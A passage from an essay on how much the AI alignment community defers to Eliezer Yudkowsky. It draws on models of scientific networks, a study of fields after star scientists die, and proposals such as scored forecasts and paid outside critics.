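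Benson-Tilsen answered that each of these questions would take a career to master, and that he couldn't have done it when he was young and just starting out. He said he had told dozens of newcomers between about 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai asked whether being paid by Yudkowsky's institute had mattered, and Benson-Tilsen replied that the pay had made him feel more obliged not to defer. Yet by his own account, he still worked on decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky did. If someone who warned others against deference could defer in this way, telling people to think for themselves probably isn't enough.

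Benson-Tilsen felt that Dai kept attributing to him a view he didn't hold, and ended the exchange by banning Dai from commenting on his posts for "grossly negligent reading comprehension". He later withdrew that description. Several readers had found Dai's questions useful.

### What models of scientific communities suggest

Philosophers of science have studied a related problem with computer simulations. The best-known are Kevin Zollman's, described in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists choose between an established method, whose success rate they know, and a new one that is slightly better. In each round they use whichever method they currently think is better. They revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone gives up on the new method, nobody collects more evidence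 about it and the group stays wrong permanently.

Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients and a new one cures 51%. In a trial of 100 patients, there is about a 38% chance that the new treatment will cure fewer than 50. If every scientist sees that unlucky result, they may all drop the new treatment. If only two colleagues see it, the others carry on, and their better results can eventually bring the doubters back.

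Zollman compared a ring, in which each scientist hears only from two neighbours, with a group in which everyone hears from everyone. Scientists in the ring found the better method more often but took longer. He also tried a wheel, which adds to the ring a central scientist whom all the others hear from. It did worse than the ring and better than the fully connected group. Of the three, the wheel is most like a field with a famous founder, so in the model a shared central figure does some harm, though less than having everyone share everything.

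In a second paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found that stubbornness can have the same benefit as isolation. A well-connected group whose members start with strong, differing opinions will keep testing both methods for longer. But if a group's members are both stubborn and isolated, they may never agree. His historical example was stomach ulcers. In 1954 a large study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, and most researchers gave up on the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. On this account, Yudkowsky's stubbornness helps the field if others, such as Christiano, hold different views just as stubbornly, but harms it if everyone is stubborn in the same direction.

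Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far Zollman's first result extends in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by varying the size of the group, the amount of data each scientist collects per round and the gap between the two methods. Having fewer links helped only when learning was hard, with a small group, little data and methods that were nearly as good as each other. Otherwise, the more connected groups were about as reliable and faster. In the treatment example, with 10,000 patients instead of 100, the chance that the better treatment looks worse than 50% falls from 38% to about 2%, so there are few misleading results that having fewer links could stop from spreading.

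Alignment research met those narrow conditions fairly well in its first fifteen years, when a handful of people worked on it with very little data and nobody could easily tell good approaches from bad. But the scientists in Zollman's model always find out how many patients recovered, whereas nobody in 2010 could test a theory of safe superintelligence, because no superintelligence existed. These scientists also share results, while much of what people took from Yudkowsky was his opinion. The models give some reason to want several research groups that don't take their direction from the same person, but no reason to avoid reading Yudkowsky.

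Slow agreement also has drawbacks. A reader of *The problem of graceful deference* sketched a similar trade-off using a model from the physics of magnets. When everyone talks to everyone, a shared belief forms almost at once but is then hard to change, while agreement among people who talk only to their neighbours takes too long to be useful. If powerful AI is a few years away, a field can't wait decades to agree.

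### When star scientists die

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), the economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied how a dominant figure affects a field. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and compared the small fields each had worked in with similar fields whose leading scientists were still alive. An early death is close to a natural experiment because it has little to do with whether the field was about to change anyway.

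After a star scientist died, former collaborators published much less in the field. People who had never worked with the star published about 8% more, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. These papers also drew on different earlier research, so the newcomers weren't simply finishing the star's projects.

The economists found little sign that the stars had kept outsiders away by controlling grants or journals, since few of them had such control when they died. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leader in the leader's own field. Newcomers also entered less readily where the star's collaborators still held influential positions, or where researchers in the field shared a closely similar approach. This suggests that a founder's influence can do harm even if he never uses it against anybody.

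There are good reasons not to apply the 8% to alignment. The life sciences have many trained outsiders who can move into a neighbouring field. Alignment had almost none in 2005, so losing Yudkowsky then might have left nobody to take over. The study also counted papers and citations, which are weak evidence of whether a field's central belief is true. The study is more relevant to alignment now, when plenty of machine learning researchers could contribute and some stay away because they associate the subject with one man. If that is common, the field is missing contributors, and their absence is hard to notice.

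### Too much influence and too little

The clearest problem with giving one founder too much influence is that it creates a single point of failure, but copied opinions are also worse opinions. Benson-Tilsen points out in *Dangers of deference* (September 2022) that a belief copied from someone else comes without the details that produced it. Someone who has worked out why AI is dangerous knows which discoveries would be reassuring, while someone who has copied the figure "99%" can only wait to see whether the person they copied changes his mind. People who defer also have less reason to look for evidence, so the whole group learns less.

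People may also adopt beliefs the leader never held, because they guess at his views from what he does in public. And if they choose whom to trust by seeing whom others trust, a founder's lead will grow by itself. Benson-Tilsen adds that when people direct money according to opinions they took from others, it attracts hype and fraud. He argues from how deference works and gives no data on how often any of this happens.

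Garfinkel's worries were more concrete. He wrote out of concern about distorted priorities and needless fear, and he also raised the small chance that someone convinced of doom would do something dramatic and very harmful. In a footnote to *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, he added that extremely high estimates without a clear justification lead some outsiders to dismiss the whole subject. He didn't want anyone to hide their real estimate to look better, and called dishonesty corrosive. A community can respond honestly to this problem by making the range of its members' views easy to see, which this community hadn't fully done by 2022. One newcomer commented on the post that they had been puzzled to find so little pushback against very confident claims of doom within ten years, and had attributed it to reverence for Yudkowsky.

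It's harder to see what a field loses by giving an original thinker too little influence, because the ideas never appear. Ngo feared that people who think aloud would be "downweighted to oblivion via cherrypicked examples". Another commenter compared such thinkers to entrepreneurs. Someone who spends years on a speculative idea that fails has already lost time and usually money. If people also refuse to listen to their next idea because of the last one, fewer people will pursue such ideas. The commenter wanted a culture where people can be confidently wrong about one thing and still get a fair hearing on the next.

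Some readers of Benson-Tilsen's post questioned whether Yudkowsky's ideas had been a benefit. One thought that a main effect of his community was to draw talented young people into building AI. Another said the uproar over Roko's basilisk should have been a warning, because it showed that calling something terribly dangerous makes it exciting. Benson-Tilsen asked who had predicted in 2006 or 2010 that this would happen with AI, and nobody named anyone. It remains a serious possibility that the community drew people into building AI, and giving Yudkowsky's probabilities less weight would not have prevented that.

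The harms on the two sides mostly come from different uses of influence. A field can read everything a founder writes, and pay him to write more, while giving his probability estimates the same weight as anyone else's. The right share of influence for a founder also changes over time. Yudkowsky's defender ranks him as the single best person to listen to only until around 2014, so his share should have fallen a long way as the field grew. Habits of deference formed in the early years would have kept it too high.

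### What a community could do about it

In *Tools for deferring gracefully*, which he posted the day after the first essay, Benson-Tilsen suggests ways for people to keep deferring while doing less damage. Several take little effort. People can say where they got an idea, so that listeners don't count it twice. They can say what would make them stop trusting someone, such as an obvious mistake in that person's main argument. If they adjust a probability towards other people's, they can also report their original one.

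The last of these is the old distinction between an inside view and an all-things-considered view, and it probably offers the most benefit for the effort. Saying "My own model gives 15%, and I say 30% because of Yudkowsky" takes a few seconds longer than saying "30%", and the listener learns much more. It isn't a complete fix, because someone who learned the subject from the Sequences may sincerely report an inside view that consists mostly of Yudkowsky's ideas.

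Another suggestion is for people who can't defend a claim to refer critics to its source. They can say that they trust a leader, Carol, on the claim, and that anyone who wants to change their mind should win the argument with her. Benson-Tilsen would then expect Carol to debate or concede, a stricter standard than he would apply to her followers, though he worries about imposing it on leaders who never asked for a following. If hundreds of people refer their critics to one man, he won't have time to answer most of them. Yudkowsky was too busy to review Garfinkel's post when Garfinkel offered him the chance to correct it before publication.

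**Scored forecasts.** These would give the community a better basis for choosing shares, and they need fewer questions than one might expect. Suppose a person claims 90% confidence on a series of unrelated questions but is really right 70% of the time. Each answer then provides on average

0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.1) ≈ 0.22 bits

of evidence that the true rate is 70%. About twenty questions would be enough to reach odds of 20 to 1. Leading researchers could answer that many in an afternoon and have results within a year or two. Yudkowsky has explained why he dislikes attaching numbers to dates, but questions can also be about what the next generation of models will be able to do or which safety methods will fail. The scores would show who is overconfident in general. They wouldn't show who is right about superintelligence, and a community that rewarded good scores too heavily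 would push its members towards safe, short-term questions.

Paying outside critics addresses a different obstacle, which is that checking a founder's argument properly might take an able person a year. That is too long for someone who only wants to settle their own opinion, but well worth it for a community of hundreds who could all use the result. Benson-Tilsen lists this among his unsolved problems. During the 2022 debate, Shah pointed out to Ngo that even on Yudkowsky's view of the world, it would be worth paying the right people millions of dollars to spend a week seriously engaging with the arguments. Yudkowsky presumably hopes they would be convinced, but a funder could pay for this without sharing that hope.

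Critics have a reason to be gentle if they depend on the community for their next grant, and to be harsh if they want to become famous for demolishing Yudkowsky. The funder should fix the fee in advance and publish the result whatever it is. It would also help to hire at least two people from outside the Bay Area who have no history with MIRI, and to have them work separately and give their own probabilities before seeing each other's. If they ended up at 10% and 80%, the community would at least know that careful people can read the same arguments and disagree by that much.
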